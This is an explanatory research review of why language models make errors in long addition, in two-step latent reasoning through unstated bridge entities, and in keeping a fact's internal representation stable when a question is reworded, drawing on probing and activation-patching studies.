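A wrong carry looks like a step error, because the model has to work out the carry from the digits. Misalignment is harder to classify. A model that puts the 3 of 314159 in the millions has misrepresented the number before adding anything, because a digit's value depends on its place. But another model may represent both numbers correctly and fetch the wrong digit when it adds them. Ni counts failures on long numbers as failures of procedure, not of representation, but for misalignment we can't tell from the answers alone which kind of failure occurred.

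### How tokens affect alignment

GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with one or two digits left over at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three. The nine-digit number 314159265 becomes 314, 159 and 265, and the middle token stands for 159 thousand. If we remove the last digit, the tokens are 314, 159 and 26, and the same middle token stands for 159 hundred. The model therefore has to account for how many digits come after a token to represent its value correctly.

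GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that every token had three digits. The size of the misalignments also suggests that tokenization contributes to the errors, because they were typically one token long. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also appear to use three-digit groups, most often misaligned the numbers by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which treat each digit as a token, were usually off by one place.

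Leftover digits can't be the whole cause of misalignment errors, since models with single-digit tokens never have leftover digits but made more of these errors overall. Any model that receives a long number as a row of tokens must track each token's position, and tokens of unequal length seem to make this harder.

### Are carry errors independent?

The compounding formula (1 − e)^n, which treats errors as independent, suits addition better if n counts only the columns where a close carry error can happen, which are those that total 9 or 10. Two random digits add up to 9 in 10 of 100 cases and to 10 in 9 of 100, so about 19% of columns are risky. A carry from the right doesn't change this share, because the risky pairs are then those that add up to 8 or 9, which are just as common.

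A sum of two 100-digit numbers therefore has about 19 risky columns. If the model gets each of them wrong 1% of the time, the chance that it makes no carry error is

0.99^19 ≈ 0.83

That is well above the 0.37 for 100 equally risky steps. The risky columns correspond to the key tokens that Arbuzov and colleagues describe.

Bie and colleagues tested whether carry errors in different columns are independent, using sums with exactly 15 risky columns. These sums are typically about 75 digits long. For each model, they chose the error rate per column that reproduced its overall accuracy, then counted how many risky columns it got right before its first carry error. The counts were often close to those expected if errors were independent, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted in the last risky column, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

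The risk of a mistake stays roughly constant until the first one occurs, so the models don't seem to get steadily worse as they move through a long sum. Because the test stops at the first mistake, it can't show whether one carry error makes another more likely.

### The carry inside the model

A model writes a sum from left to right, so it has to decide on a carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

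carry potential = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

Rounding the carry potential down gives the carry. In 314159 + 271828, the carry potential for the thousands digit is 0.9 + 0.07 + 0.017 = 0.987, so the carry is 0. If the model overestimates the carry potential by only 0.013, it carries a 1 and writes 586987 instead of 585987.

On this account, errors should be common when the carry potential is near a whole number and rare when it is near a half, and the researchers found this pattern. A curve that assumes random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted the error rates well (R² = 0.80). The account also explains the errors of the larger models in the Google study, because when a column adds up to 9 or 10, the carry potential for the digit to its left is between 0.9 and 1.1.

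The researchers then used probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the final layer, and calculated each digit from the two readings. When they replaced the probe's carry reading with the true carry, 96.0% of digits were right, compared with only 90.5% when they replaced the column sum reading with the true sum. So the model usually had the sum of the column's own digits right, and was less reliable on the carry. This is good evidence that most of these mistakes are step errors.

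Wen and colleagues also changed the digit the model wrote by pushing the hidden state toward a higher or lower carry. This is weaker evidence because they intervened in the last layer, along a line from the average state for one digit to the average state for the next. Such a push would probably change the output whether or not the line represents a carry.

The account doesn't extend to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models and found that for Qwen3.5-2B, the noise curve fitted errors in two-digit multiplication worse than a flat line. When this model got the tens digit wrong, it still got whether the digit was odd or even right 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This would make sense if the model tracks the wave with period 2 more reliably than the exact digit, but the researchers didn't look at hidden states. The Llama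 and Gemma models they tested didn't show this pattern.

### Detecting a wrong sum

If a model represents the digits and column sums correctly, a probe might detect when its answer is wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 2 2B on sums of three-digit numbers. They trained two probes on the model's internal state at the equals sign, just before it answers. One predicted the first digit the model would write, and the other predicted the first digit of the true sum. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers, although the data included many sums that the model got wrong.

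The second probe might have been doing the addition itself. To check, the researchers probed an early layer for the digits of the two operands and recovered each digit with 88% to 100% accuracy. They could not read the true sum from that layer, even though it held the information needed to calculate it. The later layers must therefore contribute something, which the researchers think is a partial and noisy version of the right answer.

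Detectors based on these probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones with more than 90% accuracy. But the test data contained about as many wrong sums as right ones, and in ordinary use Gemma gets 1.04% of such sums wrong. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. In 10,000 ordinary sums, it would flag 94 of the 104 wrong answers and about 990 correct ones, so fewer than one in ten of the flagged answers would be wrong.

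The detectors, trained only on bare sums, also worked on written reasoning. They classified the steps of word problems with about 85% accuracy when the model wrote each step as an equation, and the best detector reached 72% when the model wrote freely. This suggests that the model represents sums in much the same way in bare arithmetic and in written reasoning.

Detecting an error was much easier than correcting it. When Sun and colleagues told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation, it corrected at most 11.8% of the errors. On the longer sums that Wen and colleagues used, the same method corrected 0.08%. A model that repeats the calculation with the same imprecise carry will usually make the same mistake.

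### Sums inside word problems

Most sums in a chain of reasoning come up in the middle of a text. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the numbers in 100 school mathematics problems with others of up to seven digits. They collected the calculations that nine models got wrong in the versions with the smallest numbers, then gave each model its failed calculations again without the rest of the problem.

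They report that the models did significantly better this way. GPT-4o's result was 20 out of 40 on problems with numbers between 100 and 1,000. For most other models, the size of the effect is unclear because the paper doesn't say whether its fractions count the calculations that succeeded or those that failed again. Llama 3.2 3B's result of 127 out of 1,480 could mean it solved 9% of the calculations or 91%.

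The model would likely do somewhat better on the second attempt even if the word problem made no difference, because the researchers retried only calculations that had failed. Where a failure was partly random, any change of wording gives the model another chance to get the answer right. Retrying the same calculations in a different word problem would have shown how much of the gain comes from removing the text.

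The study also found that some models miscopied seven-digit numbers from the problem in their written reasoning, for example writing 13,337,042 for 1,337,042, so every later step started from the wrong number. These errors were a much smaller problem than wrong calculations. They occurred in 4 of 100 sampled responses from Qwen 2.5 7B, in one response each from three other models, and in none from the remaining five.

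### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced all of these and add much better. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 problems: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of the Google study, which asked for only the answer.

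With 20 problems at each length, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. The 40 longest sums are more informative because they contain roughly 4,900 risky columns. GPT-6.1 Sol got three of these sums wrong. The paper doesn't report whether each was a single carry error, but if so, the model fails in about one risky column in 1,600. The wrong answers looked just like the right ones, so a user would have no warning.

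Mistakes in a single digit also occur in counting. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a count exactly 100 too low once the counts became large. It was off by exactly 100 in 32 of 47 errors with ordinary numerals, and the same mistake was common when it wrote the number in words. The way numerals split into tokens is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

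### What exact calculation leaves open

A model that can run code doesn't need to add long numbers itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python program, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% at all lengths. It still made a few mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result incorrectly.

A model can also give a wrong answer when the calculation is built into it. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes an exact adding circuit inserted into the weights of existing models. The version based on Qwen 3.5 failed seven times. Each time, the circuit had the right number, but the model kept writing digits after the circuit had finished.

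Mohsenvand trained a small model to do arithmetic on an external sheet. At each step the model reads only three cells and writes a digit, a carry and the next operation. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur, so Mohsenvand could check all of them. The arithmetic is then exact at any length, as long as the surrounding software is correct. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can guarantee this if each step reads the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought.

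Even with exact arithmetic, a version of this model trained for conversation turned about 7% of word problems into the wrong calculation. Running code doesn't prevent such errors either, because the program uses whatever numbers the model gives it. If a model wrongly dates Tower Bridge to 1849, Python will correctly subtract that from 1932 and return 83 years instead of 38.

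## The unspoken middle term in two-step questions

Questions often describe the thing they ask about instead of naming it. To give the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model needs two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts. If the model answers "Austin" straight away, "Texas" never appears in the text, so the second step has to start from whatever the hidden states contain about Texas, which a reader can't check.

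*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2023) reports that models often get a combined question wrong even when they answer both of its parts correctly. In these cases, the bridge entity may be missing or wrong inside the model, which is a base error, or the model may represent it correctly but fail to use it, which is a step error.

### From Dallas to Austin

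In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They approximated the model's computation with features, each meant to represent one concept, and mapped how strongly each feature influenced later ones. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" raised the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

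The map also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was using both two-step inference and a shortcut on the same question. Such a shortcut presumably comes from texts that mention both cities, so it would not help with a town the model has rarely seen mentioned alongside Austin.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

One question can't show how often models work this way. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied bridge entities in newer Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a tiny change in the hidden state affects the final hidden states at the same and later positions in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts, which gives a matrix J for each layer:

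J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

scores = W · norm(J · h(ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W is the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that a hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats every hidden state as if it came from the last layer. It works well in late layers but is less reliable in earlier ones.

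The lens also gives each token its own direction in the hidden states, so researchers can swap one concept for another. In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the hidden states pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two values and left everything else alone. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

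They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, each time with a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", so swapping it would change the answer without a second step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier in the model (median across questions), which suggests that the model uses the bridge entity before it has the answer.

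Another experiment separated what a probe can read about a bridge entity from what the second step uses. The researchers averaged the hidden states from several prompts that imply the same entity through different clues. Lens directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance in the resulting vectors, but swapping just the part along those directions changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed. Most of what the hidden states hold about an entity such as Texas therefore seems to have little effect on the next step.

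The same representation can serve several questions. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the Chinese answer each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, which were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may represent small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

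The lens also works mainly on single tokens, as Barez and colleagues point out, so it is less suited to entities with longer names. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it favours directions along which small changes grow coherently as they pass through the model. A bridge entity may therefore be present even when the lens doesn't show it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings outside the Claude models, on an open-weight model, in a commentary included in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

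Other researchers have since used the lens on open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) applies it to agents that have given in to a majority and reports that they still represent the original bridge entity. The paper counts an entity as present if one of its tokens ranks in the top 100 out of at least 128,000. It subtracts the rate at which an unrelated entity meets this threshold, which is necessary because the threshold is so generous.

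### Facts that work only on their own

These studies show that models sometimes use a bridge entity, but they don't explain why models fail on two-step questions when they know both facts. Researchers also can't be sure which combinations of facts appeared in a commercial model's training data. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on invented facts.

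Their data contained 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all of them arbitrary symbols. Each entity had 20 facts of the form

(entity, relation) → entity

which makes 40,000 facts. The model had eight layers and a design like that of GPT-2, and it learned all of these facts as single questions. It also trained on 273,600 two-step questions of the form

(entity, first relation, second relation) → answer

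The researchers built the two-step training questions from 95% of the facts. I call these facts "practised", meaning only that the model had combined them with others.

 The other 2,000 facts were isolated: the model learned them equally well, but only as single questions. There were four sets of test questions, none of which had appeared in training:

| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
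|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| OI | Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| IO | Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% |
| OO | Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% |

In the standard model, success depended on whether the second fact, such as "the capital of Texas is Austin", was practised or isolated. The model could usually reach a practised fact from a new starting point, but it failed with an isolated one, even though it answered the single question correctly.

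The model learned in stages. It first memorised the two-step training questions, and at this stage the answer appeared in the hidden states before the bridge entity had clearly formed. With much more training, it began to answer the II questions, and later the OI questions. The bridge entity then appeared by layer 5, at the position of the first relation, and the answer appeared in the layers above.

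### Is it the same Texas each time?

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the II and OI questions became solvable once the model represented an entity the same way no matter which fact led to it. To test this with activation patching, they replaced the layer 5 hidden state for that entity with one from a different single fact that leads to the same entity. For example, if a question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the hidden state for Texas could be replaced with one from "the state containing Houston". If the model still answers "Austin", the two representations of Texas are interchangeable.

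They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so the model couldn't reuse an answer already stored there. Inserting random noise in place of the representation of Texas reduced accuracy, which confirms that the model needed that representation.

Early in training, the replacements mostly failed. The model had a separate representation of Texas for each context, a base error of the unstable kind. Replacements from practised facts began to work at about the time accuracy on the II questions rose, and those from isolated facts began to work later, as accuracy on the OI questions rose. The matching timing doesn't prove that alignment causes the improvement, but it makes sense that a second step trained on one representation of Texas would work on another only if the two are similar.

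### Why the second fact is out of reach

By the end of training, the model represented the bridge entity consistently but still failed the IO and OO questions. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the layers in which the model looks up facts. When a one-step question names Texas, the lower layers find Austin, and the upper layers only have to output it. When a two-step question names Dallas, Texas isn't available until layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up its capital. The model learned to do this for facts that appeared in two-step training questions, but nothing in training required it for isolated facts.

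Several tests support this explanation. For single questions, a linear formula could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the one at layer 5, as expected if the upper layers only translate a finished answer. For two-step questions, the fit at layer 5 was much worse. The researchers also blocked attention in layers 6 to 8 from the second relation to the entity it applies to. This hardly affected single questions but reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero.

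The most direct test was to teach the upper layers the isolated facts. The researchers fed in hidden states for the entity and the relation at layer 6 and trained the model to produce the right answer, without showing it any new two-step questions. Accuracy on the IO and OO questions rose substantially. These failures are therefore step errors, in which the model represents Texas correctly, but only in layers above those that can look up its capital.

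### Running the same layers twice

A looped model removes this mismatch by using the same layers twice. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four, so whatever the lower layers learn about Texas is available again after the model infers that Dallas is in Texas.

This works only if the bridge entity looks like an ordinary input when it enters the second pass. The researchers compared the bridge entity's hidden state at layer 5 with its state at layer 1 when a question names the entity directly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81 in the looped model and almost exactly 0 in the standard one.

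An appendix gives lower accuracy for a looped model than the table does, 80% on the OI questions and 60% on the OO questions, possibly because that model had fewer layers. A less thorough fix, training only the upper layers on ordinary token embeddings, raised accuracy on the IO questions to nearly 100% but lowered it to about 6% on the OI questions.

Looped models also did fairly well on real facts from Wikidata, a public database, correctly answering 74–79% of the IO questions and 62–66% of the OO questions. However, the researchers chose an unusually dense set of facts, with 7.2 two-step training questions for every practised fact. Earlier work they cite found that a standard model learns to answer even the II questions only when this ratio exceeds about 5.4, and that the ratio is about 0.5 in one common set of real two-step questions. Ordinary text may therefore give a model far less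 practice at combining facts.

### Identity bridges

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data instead of the model. They trained small models on single facts only, so every two-step question was new. They then took the model's hidden state after "the state containing Dallas" and inserted it in place of the name "Texas" in the question about the state's capital. The model couldn't answer, because its pattern for Texas as the output of one fact was unrelated to its pattern for Texas as the input to another.

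The researchers then added examples in which the model only had to repeat an entity, such as answering "Texas" when given "Texas". These identity bridges were enough for the models to answer some two-step questions. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the bridges, accuracy closely tracked the share left intact.

The improvement depended on how many facts each entity had. With one possible first relation, accuracy was close to 100%. It fell steadily as the number of possible first relations rose to nine, in GPT-2 and in models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. The decline was less steep when training started with very small parameters or penalised large ones.

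Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Feature Resemblance*. GPT-2 correctly answered 99.7% of their test questions after training with identity bridges and none after training without them. Xu and colleagues also proved that identity bridges are necessary in a simplified model. The hidden states for the starting entity and the bridge entity had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with identity bridges and 0.02 without them.

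But the test questions in this study leave out the first relation. The model receives only the equivalent of "Dallas, capital" and has to answer "Austin". It can do this if training has made its representation of Dallas resemble that of Texas, so that facts about Texas carry over to Dallas. That works when Dallas is linked to only one thing. A real city also has a mayor, a river and a founding year, and its representation can't closely resemble all of them at once. This may be why accuracy fell as the number of relations grew in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

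Identity bridges are not always necessary either. Zhang and colleagues' standard model had none and still learned to answer the II and OI questions, because its training included two-step questions that favored aligning the two forms of an entity. Large language models also see many examples of repeated names in training, since ordinary text repeats names constantly.

### How often large models combine two facts

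In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested whether large models can combine facts they learned separately. They fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked two-step questions without letting the models write out intermediate steps. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew.

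This fits the results from small models. Facts added by fine-tuning are isolated, whereas a well-known real fact probably appeared in many contexts during training, including some that required the model to combine it with other facts. The invented facts may also have been too artificial to show what a model can do with facts from its original training.

How well models answer two-step questions depends heavily on the kind of bridge entity. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, measured how often models answered these questions correctly when they knew both facts. The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. This may be because many training texts go on from a country to its capital or language, while few go on from a person's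 birth year to another event in that year. Imprecise encoding of years is a less likely reason, since models encode integers accurately.

Newer models do better. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, again without written steps. A two-step question requires the model to join facts once, and a three-step question twice. If each join independently succeeds 60% of the time, the model should get 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-step questions right, which is close to the measured 34%.

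Longer chains are harder than multiplying the success rate for each join suggests. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, and counted only questions for which the model knew every fact. The models answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly. A four-step question has three joins, so at 64% per join a model should get about 26% right (0.64³), but none of them exceeded 12%.

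The models did much better when the prompt contained the facts than when they had to retrieve them from memory. To prevent the models from using their memory, Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name and mixed in 16 other chains of facts. All three models then answered every two-step question correctly. Kimi got 99% right at three steps, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. So the models can combine facts inside a forward pass, but only over short chains.

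Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always help. When the prompt listed the connections in a random network, the same models could name a direct neighbour of a point at least 99% of the time, but could name a point exactly two connections away only 9–40% of the time. This task is harder than following one chain because the model has to explore several branches and rule out points that are also direct neighbours.

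Smaller models can fail even on a single two-step chain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then matched each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, no model reliably did better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Two-step inference seems to require much more training than recalling either fact alone.

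### Could the correct answers be shortcuts?

A model might answer the Dallas question without using Texas at all, simply because it associates Dallas with Austin. Lin and colleagues show that this is possible in principle. One of their models has a single layer and just adds up a score for each word in the question:

score(Austin) = score from "Dallas" + score from "state containing" + score from "capital"

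This model can't first work out Texas and then look up its capital, but with identity bridges it still answers simple two-step questions correctly. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence that a model used the bridge entity.

Lin and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in pre-trained language models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then left the first relation out of the question, as in "the novel was born in the city of" instead of a question about the novel's author. The right city became much more likely when the model could answer the full question, and only slightly more likely when it couldn't. They conclude that success depends on a direct link from the novel to the city. But a novel has no birthplace, so the model may have supplied the missing author itself, which would make the result a sign of two-step inference.

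A related objection is that the model may not always work out the bridge entity first. According to Lin and colleagues, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the answer can become readable in earlier layers than the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues' small model showed a similar pattern while it was still memorising its training questions. However, the model doesn't necessarily use the answer that a probe can read early.

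Shortcuts can't account for all the successes. In the experiments of Balesni and colleagues, the invented entity had never appeared in the same text as the answer, so the models had no direct association to rely on. Replacing the spider with an ant changed the answer to 6, which wouldn't have happened if the model had gone directly from webs to the number 8. But such swaps failed in 30% of trials even on the larger Claude models. Some of those failures may be due to shortcuts, and others to the lens not fully capturing the bridge entity.

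Better test questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Detkov and colleagues excluded chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain. Many pairs of non-neighbouring entities in the remaining chains could still appear together in ordinary text, so the true rate of two-step inference from memory may be lower than 37–64%.

### Writing the bridge entity down

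Written reasoning avoids much of this difficulty. Once a model has written "Texas", the word enters the next forward pass at the first layer, before the layers that look up its capital. A looped model does something similar internally. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which training with written intermediate steps brought accuracy on the OO questions to nearly 100%, higher than looping did.

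Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they removed the strongest lens directions from a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

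A written chain of thought still leaves out many small steps. A model planning a trip might write "we land in Dallas, so the state capital is Austin" without mentioning Texas. It has to combine the two facts inside a forward pass, with the same risk of failure as on a question that allows no written reasoning. The risk is greatest for unusual bridge entities and for facts the model has seldom combined with others, including facts that researchers have edited into it.

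## Whether a fact keeps its representation when the question is reworded

A model that combines two facts needs to represent the bridge entity the same way whichever fact led to it. It also needs to represent a single fact the same way each time a chain of reasoning uses it, whether the fact appears in a direct question, in a table or in French.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested this on 16 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their 4,411-item dataset contains 2,592 facts, such as the native language of Aagje Deken (Dutch), and 1,819 mathematical problems. Each item has an original question and variants that change the wording, format, surrounding context or language. The dataset has 76,766 questions in all, and human reviewers checked that the variants still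 had the same answer.

### How far does a fact move?

For each question, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token, just before the model starts its answer, and converted it with the Jacobian lens to compare layers. They then averaged the states within each kind of variant, so all the translated questions about Aagje Deken give one vector.

Much of the movement in a question's vector when it is reworded is unrelated to the particular fact. A question in French, for example, presumably prepares the model to write French, whatever the subject. To remove this shared movement, Shi and colleagues found the rotation, change of scale and shift that best mapped the vectors for each kind of variant onto those for the original questions. For each item measured, they fitted this correction without using that item. The correction removed 93% to 96% of the squared movement, and the remainder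 was specific to the item.

They then compared the remaining movement with the usual distance between two items of the same kind, such as two people's native languages:

d = remaining movement / typical distance between items

stability = 1 / (1 + d)

Suppose two native-language facts typically lie 10 units apart. If a fact moves 5 units, d is 0.5 and its stability is 0.67. Its stability falls to 0.5 if it moves 10 units and to 0.25 if it moves 30. The full score, which the paper calls latent state stability, uses the median d across the kinds of variant and averages it over the last quarter of the layers.

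Qwen2.5-7B has an average stability of 0.407 on facts, which corresponds to a d of about 1.5. A typical fact therefore moves further when the question is reworded than the usual distance to another fact. The model may still keep the facts apart, because the vectors can move in hundreds of independent directions. If a fact moves 15 units at right angles to the line between it and a neighbour 10 units away, it ends up about 18 units from the neighbour (√(15² + 10²)), so it is still closer to its starting point. Movement is more harmful when it goes toward another fact.

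### Does the order of distances survive?

Facts might also move together, so that each one changes position but keeps the same neighbours. To measure this, Shi and colleagues ranked all pairs of items in a group from closest to furthest apart, once for each kind of question, and compared the rankings with a Spearman correlation. The result is 1 if two rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Here is an invented example with three facts, A, B and C:

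| Pair | Original questions | Translated questions | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Translation increases all three distances but keeps their order, so the correlation is 1. In the new format, A is closer to C than to B, so those two pairs swap ranks and the correlation falls to 0.5.

The paper calls this score knowledge topology stability. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 on facts across the 16 models, so the order of distances mostly stayed the same. The score applies to a whole group of items, so it can't show whether any particular fact is stable.

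### Do stable facts stay correct?

To see whether stability matters for accuracy, the researchers selected the items that a model answered correctly in their original form. They measured stability on three of the four kinds of variant and accuracy on the remaining one, and repeated this with each kind left out. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, items with high stability stayed correct 83.8% of the time, compared with 66.3% for items with low stability. The difference was larger between groups with a stable order of distances and groups without one (90.1% and 65.8%).

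Differences of this size matter in a chain of reasoning. Suppose a conclusion needs five facts that the model gets right in their original wording, and each comes up again in a new form. If failures are independent, the chance that the model gets all five right again is 0.838⁵ ≈ 0.41 for the stable facts and 0.663⁵ ≈ 0.13 for the unstable ones. The chance may be higher in an English chain of thought, because the variants include questions in other languages, which lowered accuracy a lot in several model families.

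The link between stability and accuracy is only a correlation. A fact that appears often in training texts could be both more stable and easier to recall in any wording. Some groups of facts may also be easier than others, which could explain much of the difference between groups.

Another problem is that the researchers measured stability in the hidden state just before the answer, which probably already contains the answer, especially in the last layers. Their patching experiment is some evidence for this. When they inserted the state from an original question into a variant, this restored the right answer 87% of the time in the last quarter of the layers, compared with 7% when the state came from a different item of the same kind. Around the middle of the model, the source of the state made almost no difference (38% and 36%).

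A wrong answer to a translated question is enough to move the hidden state, and a fact that fails in translation is presumably more likely to fail in a new format too. For example, one model correctly gave Nickelodeon as the network for the television series *Zoey 101*, but gave MTV when the question was in another language, and its hidden state moved toward items associated with MTV. The low stability of such a fact may only reflect the model's wrong answers rather than cause them.

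If so, the hidden states should add little information beyond the outputs, which is roughly what Shi and colleagues found. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor based on outputs identified future failures with an AUROC of 0.715. Adding both stability scores raised this only to 0.733.

### Larger models are not always more stable

In two families, the largest model was more accurate than the next largest but less stable. These are averages over facts and mathematics:

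| Model | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4% | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1% | 0.480 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 70.9% | 0.606 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 75.5% | 0.532 |

The mismatch is largest in Gemma 3 1B, which solved only 2.2% of the mathematical problems but had a stability of 0.684 on them, higher than any Qwen or OLMo model. On these problems the models wrote out a solution first, and the researchers measured the hidden state before its first word, so the stability score can't show whether the calculation goes well. Gemma may represent a problem in much the same way in every version and still be unable to solve it.

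Rankings of models by stability also depend heavily on the method. When Shi and colleagues used the raw hidden states instead of converting them with the lens, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original. The correlation for individual items was 0.82, so comparisons between facts are more trustworthy than comparisons between models. The study covers only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the strongest current systems are more stable.

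### Telling true from false in altered text

Even if rewording changes how a model represents a fact, the model might still be able to tell a true statement about it from a false one. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with ten open models and four sets of statements and questions. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated the text into French and Spanish.

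A probe trained on ordinary sentences may fail on altered ones because it learned a pattern too specific to the ordinary ones. Haller and colleagues avoided this problem by training new probes on each altered version. A new probe can adjust to any shift in representation that all statements share, so if it still does worse, true and false statements must have become harder for a probe to tell apart.

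The study used three methods to judge whether each statement was correct: a linear probe, a small neural network, and asking the models directly. On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, all three had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B when the text was unaltered. Typos, changes to punctuation, unusual word order and translation lowered the scores. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the scores fell about as steeply for questions that the model answered correctly as for the full set.

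Negation, by contrast, had no effect on either trained probe and lowered only the score for direct questions. The hidden states still separated true from false statements after negation, but the model was worse at using that difference in its answer, which looks more like a step error than a base error.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models separate true from false statements well only when the text resembles their training data. They measured resemblance by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder for the model to predict. With typos, punctuation changes and unusual word order, the AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. But translation affected the AUROC more and hardly changed perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation.

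### Problems with the slopes

To compare models, the researchers fitted a straight line to AUROC as a function of perplexity and reported its "standardized" slope. On the simple statements, the neural-network probe had a slope of −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, which they describe as the least robust model, and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, which they describe as the most robust.

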